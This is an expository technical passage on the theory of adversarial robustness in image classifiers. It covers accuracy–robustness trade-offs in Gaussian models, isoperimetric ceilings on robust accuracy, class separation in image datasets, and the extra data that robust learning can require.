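In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues turned this into a general account of why adversarial examples exist. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation holds under the worst permitted change to each input. Training for clean accuracy doesn't favor robustly useful features over other useful ones. On this view, a classifier that relies on a pattern people can't see isn't making a mistake, because the pattern does help predict the label.

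Their Gaussian analysis makes the idea precise for an ℓ2 adversary and noise that varies by direction, with covariance Σ. The adversary is limited by the Euclidean length of a change δ. The Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), instead measures each part of the change in units of the noise in that direction. In directions where the data vary little, a change with a small Euclidean length has a large Mahalanobis distance, and the most accurate classifier is very sensitive to it.

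The effect on accuracy follows from the robust accuracy formula, once √(θᵀΣθ) takes the place of σ‖θ‖. The ℓ2 loss becomes

ε‖θ‖ / √(θᵀΣθ),

which no longer cancels. Recall the data with a variance of 1/2 in 490 coordinates and 1/200 in ten. Two classifiers, one using only the 490 and the other only the ten, each had 90% clean accuracy. At ε = 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm, the first keeps 87% and the second 45%. So the return of the line under ℓ2 attacks depends on equal noise as well as on the norm.

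Ilyas and colleagues measure vulnerability by the rise in a likelihood loss rather than by errors, and let the adversary pay a price C for the size of its changes. A direction with variance s then contributes

(Cs/(Cs − 1))² − 1

to the rise. With C = 4, two directions of variance 1 contribute 1.56 in total. If the variances are 1.5 and 0.5 instead, the total is 3.44, although the overall variance hasn't changed. For a given total, the rise is smallest when all the variances are equal, because the two measures of distance then agree up to a constant.

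Robust training in this model learns the correct means but deliberately wrong variances. Up to some limit on ε, a direction with true variance s gets the learned variance

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where 1/λ starts at zero and grows with the adversary's budget. Suppose one direction has variance 1, another 0.01, and 1/λ has reached 1. The learned variances are 2.62 and 1.11, so a ratio of 100 has shrunk to about 2.4. The classifier treats the quiet direction as if it were noisy and gives it less weight. Ilyas and colleagues describe this as a compromise between the data's measure and the adversary's. (The formula is for a slightly relaxed version of the problem, which becomes accurate very quickly as the number of dimensions grows.)

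In the example with 10,000 weak coordinates, the noise is equal in all directions and the mismatch comes from the adversary. The ℓ∞ bound limits the adversary's changes to a cube that extends 0.05 from its centre along each coordinate, but 0.05 × √10,001 ≈ 5 towards each corner. The weight vector of a classifier with many small weights points towards a corner.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain useful features that people can't see. They changed each training image slightly so that a standard network put it in another class, then labelled it with that class. Nearly all the labels would look wrong to a person, yet networks trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the new classes were random, where guessing gives 10%. When the new class depended on the old one in a fixed way, so that the visible features predicted the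 wrong class, the networks still classified 43.7% correctly. The small changes must have contained information about the classes that also applies to unmodified images. This is strong evidence that such features exist, though Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes.

### The best attainable combinations

Mehrabi and colleagues worked out how low the clean error of a linear classifier can be for each level of error under attack, assuming unlimited training data. Their adversary is the stronger kind that has a limit only on the root mean square movement. Both errors turn out to depend on the classifier through only two numbers:

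a = θ·μ/√(θᵀΣθ) and b = θᵀΣθ/‖θ‖*².

The first quantity, a, is clean accuracy in probits. The second, b, measures the noise in the score relative to how far the adversary can move it. For an ℓ2 adversary and noise of variance 1 in every direction, b is 1 for every classifier, so both errors depend only on a and fall as it rises. The curve of best combinations of clean and robust error then shrinks to a single point, the classifier along μ, so there is no trade-off even for this stronger adversary.

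With ℓ∞ changes, b varies and there is a real curve. In simulations with ten coordinates, the curve was short for small ε and lengthened as ε grew, so the designer had more to decide. Correlation between neighbouring coordinates also moved the curve, but followed no simple rule, because the effect depends on how the means line up with the noise.

The paper traces the curve by minimising a weighted sum of the two errors and varying the weight. It justifies this by claiming that the number of errors is a convex function of θ, which is false because the number can jump when a small change in θ flips a label from right to wrong. At every point the method finds with a positive weight on both errors, neither error can be reduced without increasing the other, but the method may miss parts of the curve. This doesn't affect the ℓ2 result, which follows from b being constant.

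Classification also has an advantage that other tasks lack: doubling all the weights changes no label. In linear regression, which predicts a number, the size of the weights matters, and Mehrabi and colleagues find a trade-off even with an ℓ2 adversary and equal noise. They show that the squared error under attack is

(√(clean squared error) + ε‖θ‖)².

If the true weights have length 1, the noise has variance 1 and ε = 1, predicting with the true weights gives an error of 1 on clean data and 4 under attack. Always predicting zero gives an error of 2 in both cases. In another regression task, which used simple two-layer networks, widening them from 250 to 1,000 units lowered both errors but didn't shorten the curve.

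*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified version of the transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on Gaussian classes. It finds that adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy here, by a fixed amount that remains even with unlimited data, except in one special case.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real networks. Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, reports one result that does not. A linear classifier was trained on one-dimensional Gaussian data with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, under attacks that moved each example by up to 20, enough to make almost all the training data look mislabelled. It still reached 84.06% clean accuracy, against a possible maximum of 84.13%. Adversarially trained networks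 on CIFAR-10 did not show this tolerance of large training attacks.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

All the trade-offs so far occur in data whose classes overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the classes in real image collections don't overlap, so a classifier need not trade accuracy for robustness. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two images with different labels, on a scale from 0 to 1.

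| Collection | A test and a training image | Two training images | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

After a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels are removed, every distance is more than 2ε. If all the classes in a distribution are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member has 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy against attacks that move an example by less than r. Such an attack leaves the example within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the label can't change. The proof of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply here because it requires attacked examples of one class to look like clean examples of the other.

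The logic is sound, but the measurements are weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples from the Gaussian data with 10,000 weak coordinates. The chance that the sample contains a pair from opposite classes that differ by less than 4 in every coordinate is less than one in a billion. The separation is therefore at least 80 times ε, compared with about seven times for CIFAR-10. But no classifier of these data can exceed 97.4% robust accuracy, and the one with the highest clean accuracy has only 23% robust accuracy. The distances are large because there are so many coordinates, and two examples of the same class are just as far apart. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation in a sample doesn't prove separation in the distribution. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare because none appeared in the test sets, but none would appear in the Gaussian sample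 either.

A better argument for separation is that people recognise most photographs and don't notice changes of this size. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile clues that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, a network that relies on such clues will lose some accuracy when robust training stops it from using them. Ilyas and colleagues describe separated data where this loss is avoidable. Many classifiers are perfectly accurate on this data, and standard training finds a fragile one, but robust training finds one with perfect clean and robust accuracy.

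Even when a perfect classifier exists, training may not find it. Yang and colleagues attribute robust networks' loss of accuracy in practice to training methods that generalise poorly, and they report that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrows the gap. Other work has found obstacles that better training might not remove. For well-separated data, *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that a network of moderate size can be robust on its training examples, but that robustness on new examples can require a size that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. If the data vary in only k dimensions, the required size grows exponentially in k instead, which is slower but can still be prohibitive. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that having too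 few training examples can also be an obstacle. When two classes are only just far enough apart, many flat boundaries separate them but only one is fully robust, and finding it takes examples from the edges of the classes.

For ℓ2 attacks on Gaussian inputs, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, give an algorithm that can in principle find a robust classifier. They consider classifiers for which the chance that an input lies within a distance r of the boundary is at most Kr, for every r. (For a flat boundary through the centre of the data, K is about 0.8.) Earlier algorithms could match the accuracy of the best classifier in this group, but their output might be fragile. The new algorithm comes as close as desired to the same accuracy, and the chance that an input lies within r of its output's boundary is at most a constant times Kr. The running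 time is a power of the number of inputs, and the exponent grows at least as fast as K² divided by the square of the permitted extra error. For K = 1 and an extra error of 10%, the exponent is of the order of 100, which makes the algorithm impractical for photographs. The guarantee is only relative to other robust classifiers, so a fragile one may still be more accurate.

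## Does a small clean error rate limit how robust any classifier can be?

On Gaussian data with standard deviation σ in every direction, an ℓ2 attack of size ε lowers the accuracy of every linear classifier by exactly ε/σ probits. A classifier with a curved boundary can lose far more. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, implies that no classifier can lose less within a single class.

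### Why a flat boundary is best

Suppose each example of one class is the class mean plus noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. A classifier's error region is the set of inputs it wrongly assigns to another class, and its clean error rate is the share of examples in that region. An attacker who can move each example by up to ε also succeeds on every example within ε of the region. For a given clean error rate, the most robust classifier is therefore the one with the fewest examples within ε of its error region.

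Mathematicians call results of this kind isoperimetric inequalities. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) describes the oldest one, about areas in the plane. Of all shapes with the same area, a disc gains the least area when a thin border is added. For Gaussian examples, the shape that gains the least is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that if a region contains a share Φ(a) of the examples, then the region and everything within ε of it together contain a share of at least Φ(a + ε/σ).

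Write A for clean accuracy on the class. The error region contains a share 1 − A = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(A)), so a is −Φ⁻¹(A), and the error rate under attack is at least Φ(−Φ⁻¹(A) + ε/σ). Subtracting this from 1 gives the ceiling:

robust accuracy ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) − ε/σ ).

| Clean accuracy on the class | Ceiling at ε = σ | ε = 2σ | ε = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 61% | 24% | 4% |
| 99% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
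| 99.99% | 99.7% | 96% | 76% |

The formula doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, but the noise gets longer as coordinates are added. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, typical noise is about 55σ long. A change of 3σ is only about a twentieth of that, yet it is enough to make any classifier with 99% clean accuracy misclassify at least three quarters of the class. More data or a better network can raise this limit on robust accuracy only by reducing clean error. To keep 99% robust accuracy at ε = 3σ, a classifier can make at most about one clean error in 20 million.

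The ceiling applies to each class separately. With two equally common classes, a classifier could get 98% of one right and practically all of the other right by a wide margin. Its overall clean accuracy would be 99%, but its robust accuracy at ε = 3σ could reach 59% instead of 25%.

Linear classifiers reach the ceiling, but others can fall well below it. The spherical classifier described earlier makes about one error in 100,000 on class +1, which allows a robust accuracy of up to 89% at ε = 3. Its actual robust accuracy is only about 50%, because its error region surrounds the class.

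### Two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), better known as "Adversarial Spheres", tested how close trained networks come to such a limit. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. Perfect accuracy is possible because a point's distance from the centre determines which sphere it is on.

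They proved that the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions. With 500 dimensions and a clean error rate of 1%, this comes to about 0.10. At one error in a million it is still only 0.21, although two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

One of their networks made no errors on 20 million new points after training on 50 million. An attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. The attack could only move points along the sphere, so every altered point was a legitimate input. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples work by leaving the region that contains real data. The same attack found no errors when the data had fewer than 100 dimensions.

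Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 networks, using three designs and five sizes of training set, and measured them at several stages of training. The average distance to an error was always close to the best possible for the network's error rate. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters followed the same curve of distance against error rate as a much simpler one. Clean accuracy therefore predicts robustness well on this task, because every network is about as robust as its error rate allows.

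The simpler design's boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients, and it makes no errors at all if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, every coefficient ended up in that range, so there were no adversarial examples. With a million training examples, the network still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were out of range. For a typical point, the coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out, but an attacker can search for a point where they don't.

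Even when Gilmer and colleagues started this network at a perfect solution, further training produced adversarial examples within 1,000 steps, although the average loss fell. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) obtained a classifier for the two spheres that was nearly perfect, even under attack, from a modest amount of data. Its method uses the fact that two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart. So the limit on the two spheres comes from classification errors, which a method suited to the task can avoid.

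### Limits that apply even without errors

Two other results from 2018 hold even if the classifier makes no errors, because they rely on the regions it assigns to the other classes. If those regions take up at least half of a high-dimensional space, most points in the space are close to them.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator produces each image from d independent Gaussian numbers. Smooth here means that moving the generator's input moves the image at most L times as far. If no class makes up more than half of the images, the isoperimetric inequality implies that a change of length 2L can alter the classifier's answer on at least 83% of them. A typical image, suitably scaled, has a length of about √d. With L = 1, the change is a fifth of the image's length for d = 100 and a fiftieth for d = 10,000.

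The argument applies to any classifier, including a person. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes can't fool people, then natural images can't come from a smooth generator with very many inputs. That seems a better conclusion than that people are easy to fool.

They also compared the limit with real networks, using generators with 100 inputs. For CIFAR-10, the limit implies that a change of at most 10% of an image's length can fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. A change of 0.02% was enough to fool an ordinary network, and 0.2% an adversarially trained one, which is 500 and 50 times smaller than the limit. For photographs of house numbers, the limit was 36%, and a change of 1.4% was enough to fool the best network.

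The same paper also proves that if two classifiers rarely disagree, then for most images there is a small change that alters both answers. But an attacker who works with only one of the classifiers may not find it, which could be why many attacks on standard networks transfer poorly.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, work with the images directly. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an image with n values is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Let U be the highest density of a class anywhere in the cube, where U = 1 means that the class is spread evenly over all of it. If the classifier assigns that class to at most half of the cube, then the share of its examples that are misclassified, or that an ℓ2 change of size ε can push into another class, is at least

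1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%, although opposite corners of the cube are 55 apart for images the size of CIFAR-10's. But the result depends heavily on U. If the class instead fills a slightly smaller cube, with sides of length 0.9, then U is 0.9 to the power −3,072, or about 10¹⁴⁰. The formula then gives a negative number until ε reaches about 7.1, which is 14 times the usual ℓ2 bound for CIFAR-10.

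### Are real images spread out enough?

Photographs fill far less of the cube than that, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Shafahi and colleagues accept that data squeezed into a small enough part of the cube can escape their limits. (Papers on this subject use "concentrated" in two opposite senses. Data that occupy a tiny volume are concentrated in one sense, and this can make robustness possible. A space where every sizeable region is close to almost everything is concentrated in the other, and this makes robustness impossible.)

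Shafahi and colleagues used enlarged handwritten digits to separate the effect of the number of dimensions from that of the spread of the data. Replacing every pixel with a 2 × 2 block of copies quadruples the number of dimensions, but they prove that the limit on robustness stays the same relative to the length of the image vector. Networks with standard training were more fragile on the larger digits, so the training must be at fault. Digits with 3,136 pixel values were also much easier to defend than CIFAR-10 images with 3,072, which they attribute to the photographs being more varied. They call the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker.

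Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove a kind of converse. If a classifier is robust to ℓ2 changes of size ε, then at least one class must have nearly all its examples in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. This is because examples safe from attack lie at least ε inside the region the classifier assigns to their class, and trimming a high-dimensional region even slightly removes almost all of its volume. For example, taking 1% off the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions leaves less than one part in ten trillion of its volume.

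Pal and colleagues infer that natural images probably do occupy such tiny volumes, since people recognise photographs despite small changes. This doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. The classes must also be far enough apart. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) considers it generally intractable to check both conditions for natural images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere results as a warning about geometry, but probably not a full explanation of adversarial examples in practice.

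The choice of norm matters too. In the cube, Shafahi and colleagues use the same formula for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, but the limits on the size of ℓ∞ changes are much smaller numbers. At ε = 8/255, the formula gives a negative value even for U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues describe sets that nearly match this weak bound, so a cleverer proof wouldn't improve it much.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extended the Gaussian inequality to other norms and to unequal noise. For ℓ2 changes, σ becomes the standard deviation in the direction where the data vary most. In the earlier example with 490 noisy coordinates and ten quiet ones, the classifier that used the noisy coordinates was as robust as this inequality allows, while the one that used the quiet coordinates was far less robust.

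For ℓ∞ changes and equal noise, the ceiling has the same formula, but ε is now the largest change to any coordinate. In the example with 10,000 weak coordinates, the ceiling for the most accurate classifier is 99.7%, far above its actual robust accuracy of 23%. The ceiling is too high because the formula doesn't account for where the other class lies.

### Measuring the ceiling on image collections

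Nobody knows the true distribution of real images, but researchers can search a collection of them for an error region with few images nearby. Gilmer and colleagues did this for handwritten digits and found a half-space that contains 1% of the digits and whose average ℓ2 distance from all the digits is 6.59. The average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3 for an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, and about 5.0 for an adversarially trained network with an error rate of 1.4%.

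Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a general method and proved that, given enough data and complex enough regions, the best region approaches the true limit. They assumed that small changes never alter an image's true class, which let them treat all classes together. For ℓ∞ changes, they covered the densest clusters of images with boxes and used everything outside the boxes as the error region.

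On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they found a region containing 14.2% of the images that grew to 29.2% when they added everything within ε. A classifier that erred exactly in the original region would have 70.8% robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a slightly lower clean error rate, 12.7%, but only 47.0% robust accuracy. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, the network looked close to the limit, with 89.3% robust accuracy compared with 91.7% for the hypothetical classifier.

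Each region found this way shows a level of robustness that is possible, so the true ceiling is at least as high as the estimate, apart from sampling error. A better search can only raise the estimate. Prescott and colleagues searched among half-spaces, favouring directions in which the images vary a lot. They first tested their method and the older one on Gaussian samples, where the smallest possible size of an enlarged 5% region was 26.0%. Their method gave 26.4%, and the older one gave 89.8%.

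On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their half-space contained 5.2% of the images and grew to 6.3%. On the digits at 0.3, a region containing 1.25% of the images grew to 1.75%, so the earlier impression that the digit network was near its limit came from a weak search. If these estimates are right, the isoperimetric argument can account for only about one percentage point of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10.

Training may not be able to produce a classifier with 93.7% robust accuracy. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) points out that for two Gaussian classes, the best error region for robustness is a half-space on the side of one class farthest from the other. A classifier with that error region would get the easiest examples wrong and the borderline ones right, which no sensible training method would produce.

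Zhang and Evans therefore looked for regions where errors were more plausible. Several people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image, and an image was scored as uncertain if those people often disagreed with its official label. On a scale from 0 to 2, scores averaged below 0.1 across all images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 across images that robust networks got wrong. For a clean error rate of 8%, requiring an average score of at least 0.17 in the error region lowered the estimated ceiling from about 90% to 82%.

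| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | Clean error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best region outside boxes, 2019 | 5.9% | 81.9% |
| Best half-space, 2021 | 5.2% | 93.7% |
| Best region of uncertain images, 2021 | about 8% | about 82% |
| Most robust network, 2021 | about 8% | 66% |
| Most robust network on RobustBench, 2026 | 6.4% | 75.3% |

The 82% is an estimate rather than a proven limit, because a future classifier might make different kinds of errors and a better search might find a better region. But even this lower estimate is well above what networks achieve.

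### No lower limit

High clean accuracy doesn't guarantee any robustness. We can modify an accurate two-class classifier to reverse its answer whenever the first input number falls in bands that are 0.002ε wide and repeat every 2ε. If that number varies smoothly over a range of several ε, about one example in 1,000 falls in a band, so clean accuracy drops by at most about 0.1 percentage points. But every input is within ε of the edge of a band, and the classifier gives opposite answers on the two sides of that edge. One of those answers is wrong, so an attacker can always cause an error, which makes robust accuracy zero. The attack changes only one number, so the result holds under both the ℓ2 and the ℓ∞ norm.

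This classifier is contrived, but standard training can produce much the same result, as it did with the ordinary ResNet-50 on the RobustBench leaderboard. Clean accuracy can rule out high robust accuracy when the data are spread out enough, but no level of clean accuracy guarantees that robust accuracy is above zero.

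## Why can robust learning need more data than accurate learning?

A classifier can also be fragile because it learned from too few examples. Schmidt and colleagues quantified this effect for ℓ∞ attacks in the two-class Gaussian model, where the mean μ has length √d and the noise σ grows like d^(1/4). Three of their theorems compare how many training examples a classifier needs for clean accuracy and for robust accuracy.

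- By Theorem 4, if σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), a single example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, however large d is.
- By Theorem 5, a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy, for ε up to 1/4.
- By Theorem 6, with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, no learning method can expect a robust accuracy noticeably above 50%.

At a fixed ε, a hundredfold increase in the number of coordinates leaves the first requirement at one example and raises the second tenfold.

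### A fixed cost in probits

The first two theorems again use the average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, as the classifier's weights. With n examples, each weight has noise of standard deviation σ/√n. While that noise is much larger than the means, the formulas for linear classifiers give

probit clean accuracy ≈ √(nd) / σ²

probits lost to the attack ≈ 0.8 × ε√d / σ

Let σ = c·d^(1/4). Clean accuracy becomes √n/c² probits, which doesn't depend on d, so one example gives 99% if c is small enough. The loss becomes 0.8 × ε·d^(1/4)/c probits, which grows with d (0.8 is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable). More examples don't reduce this loss and help only by raising clean accuracy above it, which takes on the order of ε²√d examples. Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Kernels, Data & Physics*, reach the same √d by a similar estimate.

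### Four examples instead of one

For example, suppose d = 10,000, the mean is +1 or −1 in every coordinate, σ = 6 and ε = 0.25. The proofs of the first two theorems require σ below 1 at this d, so the figures here come directly from the formula for robust accuracy.

| Examples averaged | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 28% |
| 2 | 99.99% | 69% |
| 3 | 99.9998% | 90% |
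| 4 | 99.99999% | 97% |

On 10,000 clean test examples, the first classifier would make about 31 errors, the second usually at most one, and the other two almost certainly none. Clean accuracy nearly reaches its maximum before most of the robustness appears, so a clean test set of ordinary size can't show how much robustness has improved.

The attack lowers accuracy by about 3.3 probits in every row, so clean and robust accuracy rise together on the probit scale, and clean accuracy could in principle predict robust accuracy. But it would take millions of clean test examples to tell the third classifier from the fourth. To keep 99% accuracy under this attack, a classifier of this kind needs a clean error rate of about one in 100 million, which is why it needs more data.

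The first classifier's weakness comes partly from plain averaging. Someone who knows σ and the rough size of the means can do better with the same single example by soft-thresholding the classifier's weights with a threshold of 9. This gives a clean accuracy of about 95% and a robust accuracy of about 70%. The first classifier is much less robust than this, despite its higher clean accuracy.

### Why no method escapes

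Theorem 6 has to cover every learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Schmidt and colleagues begin by drawing μ itself at random, each coordinate from a standard normal distribution. Given the training examples, the best estimate of μ is then

m = n/(n + σ²) × (the average of the examples, each multiplied by its label).

Given only the training data, new examples of the two classes follow normal distributions of the same shape, centred on m and −m. The coordinates of m have a typical size of √(n/(n + σ²)), which is small when n is much smaller than σ². If none of them exceeds ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract m from every example of class +1 and add it to every example of class −1. The two distributions then coincide, so any classifier answers +1 equally often for both classes and is right half the time on average. The theorem has a logarithm because the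 largest of d normal coordinates is about √(2 log d) times the typical size.

The theorem describes what happens as d grows, and it rules out nothing in the worked example, where some coordinates of m are larger than 0.25. If ε stays the same and σ grows like d^(1/4), the theorem starts to rule out learning a robust classifier from one example only when d reaches somewhere between one and two million coordinates, compared with about 150,000 in an ImageNet photograph.

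### A shift that ignores the classifier

The proof needs only one change per class, so the lower bound also covers shifts of the class means. Schmidt and colleagues add that the adversary doesn't have to adapt the shift to the classifier, since m depends only on the training examples.

The earlier result that a shift chosen without regard to the classifier does little harm doesn't apply here. It requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier's weights, but here both come from the same training examples. For the averaging classifier, m points in exactly the same direction as the weights, so an adversary who has the training data can choose the shift without seeing the classifier. If the shift is within the norm bound, it reduces the expected accuracy of every classifier trained on those data to 50%, whatever its clean accuracy, and the linear trend becomes flat.

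The guarantee is an average over all possible means, so a method with prior knowledge of μ could do better. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building more such knowledge into networks might help with real images. They add that the noise in these images may be small enough to make the problem easier.

### When rounding solves the problem

Their second model shows how much the need for extra data depends on the data distribution. In this Bernoulli model, every coordinate is +1 or −1. Class +1 has a fixed pattern of signs, and class −1 has the opposite pattern. Each coordinate of an example matches the pattern of its class with probability 1/2 + τ.

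With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.08, each coordinate matches only 58% of the time, yet a linear classifier that uses a single training example as its weights has a clean accuracy of about 99.5%. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.25 reduces that accuracy to nearly zero. It does the same to a linear classifier that uses the true pattern as its weights, so no amount of data would make averaging robust at this ε. Linear classifiers can only withstand changes of about the size of τ, and Schmidt and colleagues prove that even this level of robustness requires on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

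One example is again enough for robust accuracy if the classifier adds a nonlinear step, replacing each input number with its sign before applying the weights. The original numbers are all +1 or −1, so a change smaller than 1 can't alter any sign. Robust accuracy therefore equals clean accuracy for every ε below 1. The same step doesn't help in the Gaussian model, where many coordinates lie so close to zero that a small change flips their signs.

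### Smaller training sets for real images

Schmidt and colleagues then trained networks on subsets of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers), starting with subsets of about 1,000 images. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the largest ℓ∞ bounds were 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for SVHN. For each subset size and attack, they reported the best result over several strengths of adversarial training and, in some cases, several network sizes.

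In all three collections, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more images than reaching it on clean images. SVHN is the most informative because it has more than 600,000 training images. Clean accuracy on SVHN levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

CIFAR-10 was too small to show where either curve would end, but there was a clear sign of overfitting. Under attack, an adversarially trained network correctly classified nearly all its training images but only 47% of the test images. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%. The network could evidently fit the training images robustly, but it was much less robust on new ones. More data is an obvious remedy, though the experiment doesn't show how much would be enough.

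MNIST images are almost purely black and white, much like data from the Bernoulli model, so Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of their MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer. Half of the layer outputs zero for dark pixels and the other half outputs zero for bright ones, so each half ignores some small changes in pixel values. With this layer, networks needed far fewer images to become robust. At ε = 0.1, it brought robust accuracy close to the best at the time, even without adversarial training. Schmidt and colleagues tested these networks only with the step-by-step attack, which can fail when a layer hides the gradient, so the benefit may be somewhat overstated. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference, as the theory suggests.

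### How fast the remaining error shrinks

Theorems 5 and 6 say when robust accuracy becomes good, but not how fast it approaches the best possible value. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, answer this for any norm and for noise that varies by direction. If the best possible robust accuracy is a probits, the error in excess of the minimum is of order

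exp(−a²/2) × d/n

and no method can guarantee much less. Setting ε to zero gives the corresponding result for clean accuracy. Both kinds of learning therefore improve at the same rate, d/n, but a is smaller under attack.

Suppose σ = 1, the mean has length 4 and the adversary has an ℓ2 bound of 2. Then a is 4 on clean data and 2 under attack. With the same number of examples, the excess error is e⁶ ≈ 400 times as large under attack, so reducing it to the clean level takes about 400 times as much data. This comparison slightly overstates the difficulty of robust learning, because the minimum error also rises, from 0.003% to 2.3%. Relative to that minimum, robust learning is about as fast as clean learning.

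The formula applies once there are many more examples than coordinates, which takes more data than the √d examples of Theorem 5. By then the averaging classifier is no longer good enough, because with unlimited data it converges to the classifier with the best clean accuracy. Dan and colleagues instead estimate the means and the noise, find the permitted shift that brings the estimated classes closest together, and build the best classifier for the shifted classes. One of their simulations has 50 coordinates with σ = 1, the first with mean 1.1 and the others with mean 0.1. At ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, averaging levels off at 80% robust accuracy, while their method approaches the maximum of 84%.

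### Examples without labels

Much of the extra data can do without labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, start from a simple inequality:

robust error ≤ clean error + chance that a permitted change alters the classifier's answer.

Only the clean error depends on the true labels, so a training method can use unlabelled examples to make the classifier's answers stable and labelled examples to make them correct.

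In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, one labelled example and on the order of d unlabelled ones are provably enough for 99% robust accuracy, for ε up to 1/2. The two classes lie on opposite sides of the origin, so the unlabelled data spread out most along the line through the two means. The method finds that line, then uses the labelled example to decide which end belongs to which class. This takes more examples in total than the √d labelled ones of Theorem 5, but unlabelled images are usually much cheaper to collect.

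Zhai and colleagues also improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with training images whose labels they had removed. They describe two concurrent groups that added unlabelled photographs from outside CIFAR-10. Both groups used self-training, in which one network predicts the missing labels and a second network trains on those predictions. Their results beat the best robust accuracy at the time.

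### When more data lowers clean performance

More data doesn't always bring an adversarially trained model closer to a standard one on clean examples. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, study a Gaussian model in which no weight may exceed a fixed size. Adversarial training under an ℓ∞ bound of ε then gives a coordinate full weight if that coordinate's average over the training examples, each multiplied by its label, exceeds ε in absolute value, and no weight otherwise.

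If a coordinate has mean 1 and noise 2, and ε is 1.2, the average of four training examples exceeds ε in 42% of training runs. With 100 examples, it does so in 16% of runs, and with 400, in only 2%. Meanwhile, standard training gets better at using the same coordinate as data accumulate. The gap between the standard and robust models' losses on clean data therefore widens and never closes. If ε is smaller than the mean, the gap eventually closes but can grow first. At ε = 0.9, it grows for at least the first 18 examples.

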